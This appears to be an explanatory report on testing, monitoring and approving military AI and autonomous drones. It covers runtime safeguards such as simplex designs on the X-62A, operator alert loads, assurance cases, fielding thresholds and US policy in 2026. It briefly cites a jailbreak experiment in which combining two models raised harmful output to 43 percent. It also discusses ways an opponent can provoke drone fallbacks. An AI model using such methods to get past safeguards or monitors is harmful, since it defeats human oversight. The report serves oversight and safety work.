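If a wrong strike is 20 times as harmful as a missed opportunity, the model should answer only when it is at least 95 percent likely to be right. If giving no answer is as harmful as giving a wrong one, as it may be for a ship under missile attack, the threshold is zero and the model should always give its best guess.

The rule fails when the model is overconfident. If the US Air Force's target-recognition program averaged 90 percent confidence on the second sensor's data, at least half of its outputs would have passed an 80 percent threshold, though only about a quarter were right.

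### Cross-checks between sensors

A second sensor can reveal errors that don't show up in the first one's confidence score. Suppose a drone carries the launcher detector described earlier, which finds 90 of 100 launchers and raises 495 false alarms on 9,900 other vehicles. Its designers add a heat sensor with the same error rates and require both to agree. If their errors are independent, the pair finds 81 launchers and raises about 25 false alarms. The share of alerts that are correct rises from 15 to 77 percent, but the pair misses nine more launchers than the detector alone.

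Shared errors remove much of this benefit. If one in ten of the camera's false alarms comes from a truck whose engine also fools the heat sensor, about 72 false alarms remain, and only 53 percent of alerts are correct. Two copies of the same software share every fault, so the established defence in nuclear plants is using different designs, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering.

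Cross-checks also help detect false satellite signals. A drone can compare its position from satellite navigation with one calculated by matching the ground below to stored images. If the two differ by two kilometres, at least one is wrong, but the comparison does not show which. Motion sensors can provide a third estimate, though their errors grow during the flight.

### The simplex design

In a simplex design, a complex controller flies the vehicle until it nears a safety limit, and then a simple, verified backup controller takes over. *GURU* traces the idea to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one version. The software predicts where the AI's next command would put the vehicle, and then what would happen if the backup took over from there. If the whole path stays within the limits and ends in a state that the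 backup can hold indefinitely, the software allows the command. Otherwise the backup takes control immediately.

Suppose a drone must stay above 1,000 metres. It is diving at 100 metres a second, and the backup needs 300 metres to pull out. The software checks ten times a second, so the drone drops ten metres between checks. At 1,315 metres, the AI's next command would take the drone to 1,305, and a pull-out from there would end at 1,005, so the software allows the command. At 1,305 metres, the next command would take it to 1,295, and a pull-out from there would end at 995. The software blocks that command, and the backup levels the drone off at 1,005.

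The AI can be as complicated as necessary, because the backup can still save the aircraft at every step. However, the guarantee depends on the altimeter, the equations of motion and the backup itself. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup in advance by checking its plans during operation. In one case study, neural networks steering groups of simulated F-16s occasionally gave unsafe commands, but no aircraft collided.

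The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends this kind of protective "wrapper" during tests, partly because it lets testers try riskier manoeuvres. It also warns that defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. The boundary is fairly easy to define for altitude, which an altimeter measures. A rule that the drone may strike only launchers is much harder to enforce, because the monitor would need its own way to recognise one. Simplex can therefore stop an AI from flying into the ground, but it offers much less protection against attacking the wrong vehicle.

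### The X-62A and what followed

The best-documented flight example is the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight software. According to The Air Current, its "safety trips" date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. Engineers left this core system unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft in 2022 to run machine-learning models.

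DARPA (2023) reports that a safety pilot sat ready to take over during early AI flights, and that the results differed somewhat from the simulations. In September 2023 the AI flew its first dogfight against a crewed F-16, with two pilots still aboard the X-62A. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* describes how engineers retrained the AI daily and reloaded it overnight. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet.

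According to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense, the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. This is encouraging, but even 21 independent flights without a violation would show only that the violation rate is below about 13 percent per flight, and the software kept changing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that officials classified the outcomes of the first dogfights, so the record covers safety but not success in combat.

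In September 2024 the same aircraft tested a gentler kind of safeguard. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre instead of switching abruptly between them:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here *h* is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if the backup took over now, and engineers choose β to set how early the backup steps in. At zero margin, the backup has full control. If engineers set β so that the backup supplies half the command at a margin of 200 feet, it supplies a quarter at 400 feet and about 3 percent at 1,000 feet.

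Over five flights and 14 tests, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft stayed between its 18,700-foot floor and 22,700-foot ceiling, and out of the forbidden airspace. It exceeded the g-force limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded differently from the simplified model, which also ignores wind. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as the pilot pushed against the system, which began to intervene relatively far from the floor. The tests show that the safeguard can handle a hostile human pilot, but an AI might give different commands, such as much faster reversals.

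The X-62A's AI still had major gaps in its experience in 2025. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the aircraft did not integrate real sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. The sensor gap has since narrowed. In April 2026 an AI used live infrared data to steer the X-62A through 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). That month the Test Pilot School tested rules to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

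The work has now moved to more ordinary fighters. In July 2026 an AI agent flew an F-16 from the VENOM programme, which converts standard F-16s into test aircraft. The pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch (DARPA, 2026). DARPA programme manager James Valpiani said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform in war and whether people can trust it.

### Do operators have time for the alerts?

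A monitor that cannot correct an error itself has to alert somebody. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and 20 of them, or 2 percent, are wrong. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the errors and raises false alarms on 5 percent of the 980 correct decisions will flag 18 errors, miss two and interrupt 49 correct decisions. Of the 933 decisions that pass without an alert, only about 0.2 percent are wrong.

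At 1,000 decisions an hour, the stated goal for Maven, operators receive 67 alerts an hour, or one every 54 seconds, and 27 percent of them flag real errors. If each alert takes two minutes to check, one operator can check 30 an hour, leaving 37 unchecked. On average, ten of those 37 are errors and 27 are correct decisions. If the unchecked decisions go ahead, 12 of the 20 errors get through, including two the monitor missed, so only 40 percent of errors are prevented even though the monitor flags 90 percent. If the flagged decisions wait until someone checks them, the force delays 27 correct ones every hour. At half an hour per alert, the time assumed earlier for a full check of a target, checking all 67 would keep about 34 people busy.

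A less sensitive monitor may work better for a small staff. If it catches 75 percent of the errors but raises false alarms on only 1 percent of correct decisions, it produces about 25 alerts an hour. One operator can check them all in 50 minutes and stop 15 errors instead of eight. These figures hold only if the operator judges every alert correctly, which automation bias makes unlikely. A programme manager should set a monitor's sensitivity only after measuring how many alerts the actual staff can check.

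### Degraded modes

Once a monitor has found a problem, the system needs a way to respond. Sofia and colleagues describe graceful degradation, in which software reduces what a system does instead of letting it fail outright. The usual choices are to continue with less capability, hand over to a person, return to base or stop.

A reconnaissance drone that loses satellite signals should continue if it can still navigate by camera. A headquarters program that finds conflicting records about a building should hand over to a person, provided that the strike can wait. An attack drone that loses its link before anyone has approved a target should return. A robot boat in an empty test area should stop, but stopping can create a new danger, as it did when the dozen boats idled together in the US Navy's 2025 trial.

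If the link may fail, someone must choose among these responses before launch. Engineers can supply the measured error rates at each confidence threshold, but the commander should set the threshold, because the harm from an error depends on the mission. In open country, a commander might consider a wrong strike five times as harmful as returning without attacking. Under the rule for abstention, the drone then needs 80 percent confidence to attack. Near a village, the ratio might be 50 to one, which raises the threshold to 98 percent. If tests have not shown that the recogniser's scores are reliable at that level, the commander should not send the drone to attack on its own near a village.

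An approval also needs a time limit, because a vehicle that was alone when the operator approved the strike may be beside a bus ten minutes later. Sofia and colleagues list adjusting the accepted risk during operation as one benefit of runtime monitoring. For a weapon, the commander would need to set firm bounds on that adjustment, or the software would in effect set the acceptable risk to civilians.

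An opponent can exploit a fallback by provoking it. If ten drones all turn back when they lose satellite signals, one jammer can defeat the whole attack without damaging a drone. An opponent could also fly low to escape an aircraft whose safeguard pulls up too early. Designers can reduce the problem by having the drones switch to a different sensor and turn back only when several independent navigation sources fail. Removing the fallback would let a drone receiving false signals fly on, which may be worse. Red teams should therefore measure how often they can force the system into a degraded mode, as well as how often the monitor catches real errors.

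Handing over control also requires a person who is ready to take it. The test pilots in the X-62A and the VENOM F-16s were in the cockpit to watch the AI. An operator supervising twenty drones may need ten seconds to understand which one has a problem and why. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers about 420 metres in that time, which is most of the final 500 metres over which the Lupynis guides itself. The drone therefore needs a safe default until the operator responds, or if nobody does.

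### Logs and drift

To learn from a mission, engineers need to know what the system received and did. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends logging performance, events and anomalies for fault diagnosis. A useful log would include the sensor data, the model's version, output and confidence, any alert and the operator's response. But a log stored on an attack drone is usually destroyed with the drone, and jamming can prevent the drone from transmitting a log. The surviving records therefore come disproportionately from drones that returned or had a good link.

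Logs can reveal drift, a gradual change in the system or its inputs. Kapusta and colleagues list degrading sensors and worn materials among the causes, and count a model's continued learning as internal drift. The National Academies say a sensor software update can also shift the data, and call detecting such changes a major challenge.

For example, if the enemy hides every launcher under nets that defeat the launcher detector, alerts fall from 585 to 495 per 10,000 vehicles. At 1,000 vehicles a day, the daily count falls from about 58 to 50. Chance alone typically moves that count by about seven, so nobody would notice the drop on the first day. Over ten days the total falls by 90, while chance typically moves it by about 24, so an analyst who tracks the total should see the drop. But the total would also fall if the launchers had left the area, and the analyst could not tell from the count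 which had happened.

### Why battle damage assessment gives poor ground truth

To find out which explanation is right, somebody has to learn what was really there. Armed forces already examine the results of strikes through battle damage assessment, but mainly to judge whether a target needs another strike. A burnt wreck may show that the weapon worked without showing whether the vehicle was a launcher.

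Suppose a force strikes 100 vehicles that its detector identified as launchers, and 70 of them were. Analysts confirm 90 percent of the real launchers. They also mistakenly confirm half of the other 30, because the wreckage is unclear and the vehicles were listed as launchers. They record 63 + 15 = 78 correct strikes, so the detector appears to be 78 percent accurate when it was right 70 percent of the time. If developers then retrain it on the confirmed cases, 15 of the 78 examples labeled "launcher", or 19 percent, will be something else.

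The sample is also one-sided, because forces strike what the detector finds. A launcher mislabelled as a truck enters the assessment only if it fires or another source reports it. A force can get better evidence by having analysts examine a random sample of vehicles, including ones the detector did not flag, without seeing the detector's labels. It can also inspect wrecks if it captures the ground, though that may be months later.

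### Updates and incidents

Kapusta and colleagues recommend revalidating a system both periodically and after particular events, and make any declaration of assurance depend on this revalidation. A new model is one such event. The X-62A's engineers could fly a retrained AI the next morning because pilots were aboard and the safety trips had not changed, so the evidence for the trips still applied. A targeting model has no equivalent set of trusted limits, so engineers have to retest both the model and its monitor. The monitor needs retesting because retraining changes the numbers inside the network, and a distance that once marked a picture as unfamiliar may be normal for the new model.

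On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet designed to fly alongside crewed fighters, crashed shortly after take-off. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that the manufacturer, General Atomics, traced the crash to an autopilot miscalculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* describes the autopilot as a newly designed, high-performance one. Engineers adding a simplex safeguard to such an aircraft need to check that it does not take its weight figures from the same calculation, because the same error would then make the safeguard predict the wrong recovery path.

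General Atomics paused flights, changed the software and applied the lessons to its other aircraft. The YFQ-42A has since fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026).

Most errors cause no crash, so a reporting system that records only accidents misses them. In the monitor example, the 18 errors the monitor caught are as informative about the model as the two it missed, and engineers can learn from them without loss of life. Units will report caught errors only if reporting is quick and does not get the operator punished. The reports also have to reach other units that use the same model, because another crew may not catch the same error.

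## Combining the evidence into a decision to field

An official deciding whether to field a system may have test reports, a proof and a description of its monitors, each covering a different part of the mission. To combine this evidence, the official needs to work out which parts of the mission it supports, using an assurance case, and how much confidence the decision requires, with the help of a short calculation.

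### What an assurance case contains

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use in stated conditions. It is organized as a tree, with a claim about the mission at the top and, below it, sub-claims that would together make that claim true. Each sub-claim rests on evidence such as test results or proofs. A good case also lists its assumptions and any known evidence against it.

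Kapusta and colleagues use the same top claim for every system: within its defined scope, it "will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks". Developers have to specify the scope, outcomes and risks for their own system. If they leave these vague, no test result could contradict the claim.

The argument that links evidence to claims is easy to neglect. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that testers examine one version of a system under particular conditions, at a sample of points and with chosen measures. The results support a claim about the fielded system only as far as all of these match its real use. A case that presents claims and evidence without arguing for this match only appears to provide assurance.

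### A drone that must identify vehicles while jammed

Suppose a force wants a drone to hunt missile launchers while the enemy jams its radio link and satellite signals. The top claim is that on clear summer days over open country, the drone will find its launcher and attack nothing else on at least 80 percent of missions. All figures in this example are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumptions and counter-evidence |
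|---|---|---|
| The drone reaches the search area | 60 jammed flights without a failure (failure rate below 5%) | Assumes that enemy jammers resemble those on the range |
| It tells launchers in the open from other vehicles | Two errors in 61 flights (error rate below 10%) | Assumes that enemy vehicles resemble those on the range |
| It never attacks outside the approved area | A proof about the code that blocks such attacks | Assumes that the drone knows its own position |
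| It turns back in fog or with a dirty lens | A monitor that raised an alert on all 29 trial flights in such conditions | The monitor may miss other unfamiliar conditions |
| It recognises launchers under nets | None; its robustness certificate covers only small changes to pixels | It found only three of ten launchers under captured nets |

The last sub-claim is unsupported, and the only trial counts against it. The official can judge how much this matters by adding the failure rates, because the chance of at least one failure is never greater than their sum. Navigation and recognition in the open account for at most 15 percent, which leaves five percentage points for nets. If the drone misses 70 percent of netted launchers, as it did in the trial, netting about 7 percent of launchers is enough to use up those five points, and the enemy can easily net more than that.

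Writing the case down also shows that the proof about the approved area depends on the drone's estimate of its own position, so the same navigation error could send the drone to the wrong place and make the boundary useless. The case cannot rely on a pilot to confirm the target either, because jamming has cut the link.

Evidence about parts can mislead even more when the parts are AI models that work together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which a malicious user got harmful output less than 3 percent of the time when attacking either of two models alone, but 43 percent of the time when combining them. The experiment did not test a headquarters system, but it shows why the case for a team of AI agents needs tests of the whole team.

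### The simplest fielding rule

Let *p* be the probability that the system works, meaning that its top claim is true in the coming operation. If it works, the force gains *B* compared with its present method. If it doesn't, the force loses *L* compared with that method. Fielding the system is better on average when

pB > (1 − p)L

Adding *pL* to both sides and dividing by *L* + *B* gives

p > L / (L + B)

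If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 90 percent. This is the earlier abstention rule applied to a whole system instead of a single output.

The threshold depends heavily on the use, as these illustrative values show.

| Use | Loss from failure | Required probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting photographs that analysts will check | B/4 | 20% |
| Reconnaissance flight | B | 50% |
| Strike in open country | 9B | 90% |
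| Strike near a village | 99B | 99% |

A good alternative raises the threshold, because the force has less to gain and more to lose. Suppose a new drone hits its target 75 percent of the time if it works. If it doesn't work, it hits nothing and does harm equal in value to 0.75 of a hit. Where jamming has reduced the current drones to a 15 percent hit rate, *B* is 0.60 and *L* is 0.90, so the threshold is 60 percent. Where the current drones hit 65 percent of the time, *B* is 0.10 and *L* is 1.40, so the threshold rises to 93 percent. The same evidence could therefore justify fielding the drone on one front but not on another.

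The probability *p* is harder to obtain than it looks in the formula, because a passed test alone does not determine it. Suppose 80 percent of working systems and 5 percent of failing ones would pass a test. If the official thought beforehand that the system had an even chance of working, a pass raises that to 94 percent. If the official started at 20 percent, because only one in five similar projects had worked, a pass raises it to 80 percent. With a threshold of 90 percent, the official would field the system in the first case but not in the second.

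### When another test is worth the delay

A further test is useful only if some result would change the decision. The force should field the photograph sorter if its chance of working is above 20 percent. Suppose that chance is now 80 percent, and that 90 percent of working systems would pass the proposed test, as would 10 percent of systems that don't work. Even if the sorter failed the test, its chance of working would still be 31 percent, which is above the threshold, so the force should field it without running the test.

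Now apply the same test to a strike drone whose threshold is 90 percent and whose chance of working is also 80 percent. Fielding it immediately would lose an amount equal to *B* on average. If the force instead tests the drone and fields it only after a pass, the average gain is

0.8 × 0.9 × B − 0.2 × 0.1 × 9B = 0.54B

If the drone's chance of working is 95 percent before the test, fielding it immediately gains 0.50*B* on average, while testing first gains 0.81*B*. But the force gets nothing from the drone during the test. If the gains and losses build up evenly over the drone's useful life, testing first is better only if the test takes less than about 38 percent of that life. For a drone that will be useful for a year before the enemy adapts, that is about four and a half months. If the enemy will adapt in six weeks, a four-week test would take up two-thirds of the drone's useful life,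 so the force should field it immediately.

At 80 percent, however, the force should run the four-week test even if the drone has only six weeks of useful life, because two weeks of gain are better than fielding it untested and losing on average. Urgency therefore justifies skipping a test only when the evidence already meets the threshold. Urgency can also lower the threshold by making the present method worse. For example, *B* is much larger if a defensive line will collapse without the drone than it is on a quiet front.

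### What the rule leaves out

The law of armed conflict sets some limits that apply regardless of military gain, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Legal review therefore has to come before the calculation, and a large *B* cannot justify fielding a weapon that fails the review.

*L* also depends on whose losses planners count, and planners rarely live near the target. If they include only wasted drones and exposed troops, *L* might be nine times *B*, which puts the threshold at 90 percent. Adding the expected harm to civilians might raise *L* to 49 times *B* and the threshold to 98 percent.

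Uncertainty about *p* matters too. If one expert puts it at 85 percent and another at 95, the average is exactly at the 90 percent threshold, and the formula gives the same result as if both were sure of 90. If a test could settle the disagreement, that is a reason to run it. Drones that use the same model can also all fail at once (common-mode failure), so a force that couldn't survive losing them all should set a higher threshold than the average gain requires.

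For these reasons, the calculation is most useful for identifying whether officials who disagree about fielding a system differ over the evidence, the harm or the alternative.

### Three published frameworks

Kapusta and colleagues (2025) describe a three-phase framework for building and maintaining a case. Developers prepare for assurance, establish it, and maintain it after fielding. In the first phase, they write the claims and decide who will review them and how, before the results are available. The system leaves the second phase only when the people responsible accept the top claim.

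The framework is meant to bring together reviews that military organisations usually run separately. For example, security testers might check a robot only for ordinary software flaws, while a safety board checks only its mechanical parts. Both could approve the robot even though a misleading image can steer it into danger. However, the framework does not set an acceptable level of performance or risk, and Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programmes need more detail before they can apply it.

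Browne and Bailey propose a readiness scale for AI to make up for the gaps in the Pentagon's hardware scale. They assess a system on five criteria:

- alignment, or whether it follows the commander's intent and limits
- justified confidence from testing
- governance
- the quality of its data
- the readiness of its users.

A system must meet each criterion separately, so excellent data cannot compensate for untrained operators. In an urgent case, however, a force might field a system that only partly meets one criterion, if it records and mitigates the shortfall. Grades are easier to read than a long argument, but they leave out information. A vision model trained on summer images might deserve a high data grade in July and a low one in January. Browne and Bailey would handle such gaps with caveats like "do not use in X condition", which a commander may find more useful than the grade.

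Britain's main policy is the Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It requires confidence in a system to match how much people rely on it, and deliberately provides no scale of dependability. The people who own the risk must judge whether the evidence is adequate. The level of approval depends on the ethical risk that remains after safeguards. Minor and moderate risks can stay within one part of the ministry, major ones need defence-wide oversight, and severe or critical ones go to a top civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. The ministry must not adopt the AI if too much uncertainty would remain about whether the system is acceptable.

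JSP 936 also compares AI with what it replaces. For example, developers may be able to argue that software for planning vehicle routes carries no more risk than the human planners did. This comparison is a sensible way to keep *L* realistic, but it works only if someone has measured how often the humans fail. Few headquarters have done so, as the earlier discussion of target reviewers showed.

Putting the directive into practice has been slow. Its cover note calls it an "aiming point" because many supporting tools are still in development. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, Cockburn and Farrow found eight areas of difficulty in applying it, including how to judge whether evidence and argument are adequate. Public-sector staff interviewed in 2025 for *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues,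 2026) described AI assurance in defence as "nascent" and "not mature".

Britain has a standard form for describing each model and a facility, the AI Model Arena, that tests models in realistic and hostile conditions. But CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) finds no defined process for using the arena's results to monitor a system after it enters service. An official could therefore approve a model on good evidence that nobody later uses to check whether the model has changed.

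None of these frameworks gives a number to compare with *L* / (*L* + *B*). That is reasonable because the threshold depends on the mission, but an organisation can complete every step without stating how much confidence it needed.

### Confirmation bias and paperwork

People who set out to show that a system is fit for use tend to look for supporting evidence. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this criticism of safety cases (assurance cases about safety) in 2011, and argued that engineers should try to show how a system could be unsafe. The other common complaint is that programmes end up producing a case because they have to, and nobody uses it to find problems.

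In 2006 a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise. The review also found that the independent adviser had not done its job properly. Independent review therefore helps only if the reviewers have the time, access and authority to reject the case.

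Reviewers also need expertise and agreed criteria. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a report on discussions with people involved in certification, identifies a problem in the lack of objective criteria for accepting a case. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same verdict. A programme could check whether they do simply by giving the same case to two teams and comparing their verdicts.

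Another remedy is to write doubts into the case. Engineers use the term "defeater" for a specific reason why a claim might be false. They must answer each defeater with evidence, narrow the claim or admit that the doubt remains. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) gives an example from the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The case relied entirely on one set of monitors to detect dangerous losses from the particle beam, and the defeater was that those monitors might fail. The jammed drone's boundary code has the same weakness, because it relies entirely on the drone's position estimate.

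An AI wrote that defeater, along with 170 others for the CERN system and a car's cruise control. AI can make raising doubts much less work, but engineers must still separate the serious ones from the trivial, or the list just adds paperwork. AI can also write a persuasive case for a bad system, so a long, polished document is weaker evidence of careful work than it used to be.

The critics are right that a case adds no evidence of its own. Its advantage over a set of test reports is that it can show where evidence is missing, as in the last row of the drone's table. An official should be suspicious of a case that shows no such gaps.

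### Approval with conditions

Officials can often limit an approval to the uses that the evidence supports. Suppose a drone has a 97 percent chance of working in summer and a 70 percent chance in winter snow, half its missions fall in each season, and *L* is nine times *B*. On average, it would gain 0.70*B* per summer mission and lose 2.0*B* per winter mission. Approving it for the whole year would lose an average of 0.65*B* per mission. Approving it only for summer and using the present method in winter would gain an average of 0.35*B* per mission over the whole year.

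JSP 936 allows limits of place, time and function, and the Ministry of Defence requires users to monitor whether conditions still match those in which the AI has performed acceptably. A condition helps only if someone or something can tell when the system is about to break it:

- **Place.** Software can keep a drone inside an approved area, as long as the drone knows where it is. Under jamming or false satellite signals, the boundary needs a margin at least as large as the likely navigation error.
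- **Target type.** Approval might cover launchers but not trucks. Software struggles to enforce this limit, as it did in the simplex design. A rule such as "only on this airfield, where there are no civilian vehicles" is easier to check.
- **Weather.** The crew can check the forecast before launch, and a monitor can watch for fog. The approval should give measurable limits, such as minimum visibility, since crews may disagree about what counts as "poor weather".
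- **Period.** An approval can expire on a fixed date or after an event, such as a software update or the appearance of a new kind of camouflage.

Time limits are especially important for AI agents that store information from earlier tasks, because their behaviour can change without any update. Richard and colleagues discuss keeping a frozen copy of the approved system, giving it some of the same inputs as the fielded one and comparing the results. They describe fielding such systems as a continuing decision and recommend that someone be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. They also caution that many of the proposed methods have not been validated in command and control.

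Conditions on approval can't remove every gap. The official can exclude snow and villages from the jammed drone's approval, but not nets, because the enemy decides when to use them. The official can instead limit what the force relies on the drone to do. The drone could hunt launchers alongside other methods, since each launcher it finds is a gain, but the official should not let a convoy cross open ground on the assumption that the drone has found them all.

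## Who requires and checks the evidence

An official can attach sensible conditions to an approval only if somebody has gathered evidence and somebody else has checked it. In the United States, several documents assign these duties. The government has been rewriting most of these documents since January 2026, after cutting the staff who do much of the checking.

### Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, is the main US rule on autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Developers must show through realistic testing that such a weapon works as expected against adversaries who adapt to it. Senior officials review the weapon before development and again before fielding, unless the deputy defence secretary waives the review because of urgent military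 need.

The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Whether a system gets the senior review depends on how officials classify it. A drone with target lock is semi-autonomous, and therefore exempt, because a pilot picks the vehicle it chases. A drone that searches an area and picks a vehicle itself would normally need the review. The directive does not cover Maven Smart System because it is not a weapon, although a wrong entry in it can lead to a strike on the wrong building. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the definitions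 need an update.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised version was public by early December. The Pentagon may have finished the revision without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. As far as outsiders can tell, the 2023 text still applies.

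### The January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy calls for the armed forces to field the newest frontier models within 30 days of their public release. It also sets up a board that can waive non-statutory requirements, meaning those that Congress has not written into law. The board cannot waive operational testing of major weapons programmes, because Congress requires it. But the Pentagon's manual on testing AI is not a law, so the board could apparently waive the manual's rules, such as the one that testers withhold part of their data from developers.

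Thirty days is long enough for some tests but not others. Ruling out a 1 percent failure rate on each of 50 headquarters tasks takes 14,950 trials, or about 500 a day, which is feasible where a computer can grade the answers. Comparing a staff's performance with and without AI, in the earlier example, takes 712 simulated missions, or about 24 a day, and no headquarters could spare officers for that every time a company releases a model. A 30-day rule therefore favours evidence about the model over evidence about the people using it, even though experiments on automation bias show that people often fail to catch a model's errors.

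Hegseth took a more careful approach to speed in a September memo on counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. If tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim or time-limited approvals while others complete the paperwork. Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth issued an amended text in November.

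Much of this saves time without discarding evidence. The main risk is in reusing test results, which the memo allows for commanders who face the same threat. A detector that one unit tested over a desert may do worse over a snowy port, even against the same drones.

Hegseth is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission includes building unmanned capabilities rapidly and at low cost, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Officials planned to talk to Congress by the end of December about powers to buy equipment. If the command buys the drones it promotes, it will have less reason to publicise their faults, so outside testers will matter more.

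### NSPM-11 and vendors' limits on use

Trump's order to revise the directive is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. The memorandum makes national security agencies responsible for rigorously testing the AI they adopt and ensuring that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions.

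The definition of robustness is demanding because it covers distribution shift, which has caused many of the errors described earlier. But neither definition includes a number, so each agency has to decide how much failure it can accept. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods to White House officials, who may decide not to publish them.

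NSPM-11 also requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The January strategy had already called for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

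The best-known dispute over such limits involves Anthropic, whose Claude model is used in Maven. In February 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier models were not yet reliable enough for that. The Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful uses to allow.

Both sides have a point about reliability. If a supplier can switch off a model, one company's decision could stop every unit that uses it, which is a common-mode failure. The ban on unapproved changes also helps testers, because it keeps the fielded model the same as the one they tested. But a developer has often tested its model far more than any customer has, and its refusal to support a use may be the best available warning that the model is unreliable for that use. The government could keep control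 of the model and still ask for the test results behind the refusal.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. The Pentagon has not released the document, but Bloomberg obtained it, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries Bloomberg's account. A new chapter on the future describes a shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. According to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, which summarizes the same reporting, the doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI outputs without human control. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

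A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the chapter, which describes future systems, because the official was describing present ones. But the latest public version of the doctrine dates from 2018, so outsiders cannot see what safeguards the doctrine includes for the change.

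The change would require stronger evidence because a strike initiated by the AI goes ahead unless someone steps in, whereas a target that nobody has time to examine is left alone if a person has to initiate the strike. In the earlier example of an operator with too many alerts, two of 20 errors an hour got through when flagged decisions waited for a check, and 12 got through when they did not, with the same model and monitor. Evidence that a system is safe when a person initiates each strike therefore does not show that it is safe when a person only monitors.

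### What Congress may add

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence policy act on 10 June. The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, but would also put much of Directive 3000.09 into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon's operational test office would make sure systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", according to the Arms Control Association.

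Much of this repeats the directive, but a law is harder to set aside. A defence secretary can rewrite a directive, and the strategy's board can waive the department's own rules but not those set by law.

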